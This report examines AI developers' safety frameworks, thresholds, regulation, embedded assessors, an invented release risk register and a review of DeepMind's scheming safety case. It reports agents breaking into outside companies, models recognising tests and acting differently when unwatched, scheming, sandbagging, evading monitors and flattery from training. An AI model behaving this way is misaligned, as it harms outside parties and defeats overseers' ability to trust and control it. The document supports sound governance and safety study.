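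In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, the company said it believed internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. thezvi called this unjustified. The central estimate was a 1.88-fold speedup, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more. METR had recently estimated a speedup of about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as 3-fold, for a different internal model.

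The 2024 rule would have required Anthropic to show that the model was well below the threshold, which it could hardly do if the model had about a one-in-three chance of having crossed it. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so a central estimate just below 2 can be enough to continue as before.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated the document it had filed with US regulators to prepare for selling shares to the public. In the update, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The safety assessment published a day earlier did not include this determination. The two documents may be consistent, since the assessment concerned a particular model and the filing concerned the company's overall progress, but someone who read only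 the assessment would have got the wrong impression.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold in April and July. The July revision said the threshold would not count as met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that this had been difficult to define. Each revision may have improved the definition, but when a developer can keep adjusting a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the changes are improvements or just convenient for the developer.

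Biology has been less of a problem so far. In September, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological weapons but not new ones. It still gave the model the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, which resemble its plan for the higher threshold. A mistake about whether the model had reached that threshold would therefore have mattered less.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

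Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High", which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", which could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

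| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a threshold | Left to judgement; the company has often applied safeguards as a precaution | Left to judgement on all the evidence | Tests give an early warning before a model reaches the critical level |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; sometimes the board and trust too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
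| Proof required of safeguards | An explanation of how effective they are and what risk remains | A report showing that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case showing that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level |

In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of applying its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

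Google DeepMind's early warnings are similar to the drone company's records of parachute opening times as well as failures. They are useful if the gap between the warning level and the critical level is wider than the improvement from one model to the next. Otherwise, a new model could reach both levels at once.

None of the three frameworks sets a maximum failure rate for safeguards. A developer can show that its filters resisted weeks of expert attacks, but its own managers still decide whether that is "sufficient". OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Competition therefore affected these policies before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

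### What the EU and California require in writing

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework with criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the model and its safeguards. By the time the developer puts a model on the European market, it must normally also have given the EU's AI Office a report that covers:

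- the model, its risks, and the tests and mitigations;
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold;
- how the developer reached its decision, and whether outsiders contributed.

Many engineering reviews would benefit from the third item. If a developer accepts a risk because its model cannot evade oversight, for example, the report should list an improved ability to evade oversight as a reason to reconsider the decision. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, though the Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

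California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, judge before release whether their mitigations are adequate, and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

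SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and decide what risk is acceptable. This gives them an incentive to promise less, since each commitment is one they could be penalized for breaking. thezvi asked whether Anthropic had softened its commitments in version 3.0 partly to avoid violating the law. Anthropic gave other reasons, and it has a separate compliance document for such laws, so the suspicion remains unproven. A legal minimum for what developers must promise would remove the incentive.

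### Assessors with access inside the companies

An outsider who reads only a finished risk report can check its reasoning but can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient test. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February report, METR assessed whether the company had provided enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous and whether the evidence supported its claims. An assessor needs access to the company's records to check much more than that.

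In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their August review before this announcement and expected different terms in future.

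OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements could expose gaps like those hidden in the Nimrod safety case. An assessor inside the company can compare a risk report with the original test results and ask the engineers what they left out.

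The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power, because examiners get their access from the law and work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and under Anthropic's policy the company still decides whether to release. The assessors' main power is to publish what they find, so the timing of publication matters. If OpenAI asked for a month's delay and the assessor agreed, a warning written a week before a launch would reach the public three weeks after people had started using the model.

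## Open-item registers and staged reviews applied to AI releases

An AI company's internal assessor could spot missing evidence faster if the company kept a register like the drone company's. Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that answers questions and works as an agent. Its register has one entry for each property that tests cannot yet measure well: dangerous capabilities (M1), safeguards against misuse (M2) and behavior when the stakes are high (M3).

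### A register for an invented model

The first half of the register describes the gaps.

| | Requirement | Evidence so far | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The model raises a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon by less than X percentage points (X is TBD) | It passes most short biology tests | The tests do not show what a novice could do in a laboratory | Catastrophic; probability TBD |
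| M2 | Experts need more than 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak (500 is TBR) | Two teams found none in 300 hours | Thousands of users will try for months | Catastrophic if the model fails M1; probability TBD |
| M3 | The agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one in Y high-stakes tasks (Y is TBD) | No breach in 1,000 staged tasks, but it mentioned a possible test in 900 | It may act differently when it does not suspect a test | Catastrophic; probability TBD |

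The second half sets out what the developer will do about them.

| | Next test | Interim limit | Who accepts the risk | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Novices try harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model | Biology filters for everyone except approved laboratories | Chief executive | The trial shows a rise of X or more (TBD) |
| M2 | Continue the attacks to 500 hours, and repeat them after each change to the filters | Access only for customers who have proved their identity | Chief executive | A universal jailbreak that staff cannot block within a day |
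| M3 | Repeat the tasks while suppressing the internal signs of test awareness | A person approves any use of passwords or change to a live system | Chief executive | Any confirmed breach that harms an outsider |

The developer can fill in 17 of the 24 cells today. Another has a provisional value, and the remaining six are marked TBD. All six concern how likely the harm is or how much of it would be unacceptable. The developer knows what it has tested and what it will test next, but it does not know what result would be good enough.

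M1 and M2 belong to the same hazard, because a jailbreak does much less harm if the model could not help a novice anyway. Until the laboratory trial ends, the developer should rank M2 as if the model had failed M1.

Evidence for M1 is also getting harder to find. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that developers justify releases partly by putting an upper bound on a model's risk. A test can supply that bound only if the model fails some of it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an example from software. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a developer had set a limit of 24 hours, it could not have told whether the model exceeded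 it.

### Five commitment points

The developer commits itself in stages, each harder to reverse than the one before. The conditions in the last column are again invented.

| Commitment | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains afterwards | Condition for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Mostly, by stopping the run and deleting the model | The money spent | Tests for all three entries have owners and budgets |
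| Use inside the company | Partly, by switching the model off | Code it wrote, and any successor it helped to train | The limit for M3 is in force |
| Limited access | Partly, by closing accounts | Whatever customers learned or agents did | The limits for M1 and M2 are also in force |
| General access | Partly, with much more disruption | The same on a larger scale, and customers who depend on the model | The developer has values for X and Y, and results that meet all three requirements |
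| Release of the weights | No | Every copy | The model meets M1 and M3 without filters or monitoring |

Releasing the weights needs the strictest condition because anyone with a copy can remove the filters and ignore a withdrawal. The interim limits and triggers in the register then have no effect, so only evidence about the model itself can support the decision to release.

Developers face the least outside scrutiny when they start using a model internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. Harm can begin at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

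Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that US law require a risk assessment before each training run and before internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was only partial because smaller experiments continued, but it shows that a developer can delay work at the first commitment point.

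### Who sets the limit

The TBDs in the invented register resemble gaps in real company policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower marks to phrases such as "may consider" than to firm promises. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups. The results below are from a later revision of the study.

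| Group | Median | Best company | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet listed. The last column suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying each other, especially in governance. A company that copied everything would still reach only 39% on analysing risk, so some of the methods may not exist yet.

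The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with careful habits but a short policy would score badly, and one that set its danger thresholds far too high could score well. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

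Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the FAA decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, whereas AI developers set their own thresholds. Some developers treat a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a signal to add safeguards. Many leave out a safety margin for errors in testing. It is also unclear how to combine risks, such as whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. Ziosi and colleagues list these as open problems and deliberately propose no solutions.

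In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that in safety engineering, regulators, users and developers together decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. In their example, a developer cannot remove everything about weapons from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a further safeguard. The refusal training relies on people's ratings of the model's answers, which can also make the model flatter its users, and the owner may choose to accept that risk. Under this division of roles, the invented developer's chief executive could own the risk in M1 but should not be the only person to choose X.

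Under British safety law, owners are expected to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle would help with a model that had a tiny chance of causing human extinction, where the severity seems infinite. But if the harm counts as infinite, no effort to reduce the risk is disproportionate, so the principle helps only after someone has put a finite value on the harm.

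### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one.

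Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case by trying to show that the model was unsafe. They found gaps that an engineering review board would recognise:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, such as a loss of more than $1 billion in one incident.
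- The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not specify what future behaviour would make the argument invalid, although developers are actively working to improve some of the abilities it assumed the model lacked.
- DeepMind listed doubts about its own argument but neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

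The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Ordinary checks failed to stop it even though nobody was hiding anything. This is a good counterexample, because a model that could get one bad change approved would not need to deceive anyone for long. Their other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold.

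They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit, and they could find these gaps only because DeepMind had published it.

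### Objections and replies

Engineers can derive safety requirements for cars and nuclear plants from regulations and standards, but AI has no equivalent. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases. A register full of TBDs can still be useful. The drone company also had to choose its limit of one injury in a million landings, and a visible TBD makes it harder for a developer to choose X after seeing the trial result. NASA lets a project leave values missing until delivery. By that standard, the invented model could go to a limited group of customers but not to the public.

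A deeper difficulty is that AI developers train a model's behaviour rather than design it. The drone company can thicken a casing wall, but an AI developer usually can't find the part of a network that causes rule-breaking and repair only that part. Any retraining may also invalidate earlier evidence about all three properties. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers still make choices throughout a model's development, and that a safety case should include evidence about those choices as well as the final tests. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. This could help with M1 more than with M3, since early evidence reviewed by Ziosi and colleagues suggests that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

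Engineers can also limit a component that they do not understand. A fence around a landing pad works whether or not anyone can explain the landing software, and requiring human approval for passwords limits M3 in the same way. This approach is sound while the limits hold, but it gets weaker as models become better at evading monitors and customers ask for agents that need less approval.

Speed is a more practical problem. The review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, while Claude Opus 4.6 overtook the previous leader on METR's chart after only two months. An outside review could easily finish after the model is obsolete. But the work came to about four person-months, so six people working full time might have finished in three weeks if they could have divided it efficiently. Reviewers who already knew the argument could also focus on what had changed.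 Developers can also change their schedules. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The column recording who accepted each risk may be the register's weakest, even when every entry has a name. The chief executive who accepts the risk also profits from the release, while most of the people who could be harmed have no say. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A company can rightly reply that someone has to decide and that a named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee, but this does not give the public a say. Amodei's proposals would go further by letting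 a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Without such a regulator, a developer cannot fill in this column well.

Finally, a company may mistake the paperwork for safety, as happened with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", and Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create false confidence about dangers that nobody has identified. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The best protection is to make each entry block a step in the release. If staff cannot issue customer accounts until the filters in M1 are running, the register affects the release even if no senior manager reads it. The register would still miss any danger that has no entry, so the developer should pay some testers to look for harms outside the list.

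### Perplexity as a limit on training

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure progress at the first commitment point. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

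Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity follows from that:

Perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Developers measure both after pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well.

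On OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss limit doesn't require developers to know in advance which dangerous ability to test for, and they could apply it during training, before anyone uses the model.

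Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that society could relax as safety measures improved. NDTV Profit reports that they wanted the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor their models.

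Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

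| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

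Kaplan also argued that developers could cheat by changing training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

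Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also proposed placing independent auditors inside the companies and having a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

The two positions overlap, since Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and had asked for additional measurements. Kaplan's measures are closer to the properties in the register, but they rely more on tests that a model might recognise or deliberately fail. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to manipulate, though its developer could still do so. A rule that stopped development when either kind of measure reached its limit would make it harder to use reinforcement learning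 to get round the loss limit.

Such a rule would still need numbers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, also lacks a success criterion. Without one, developers could declare the milestone met whenever a model was ready to cross the limit.
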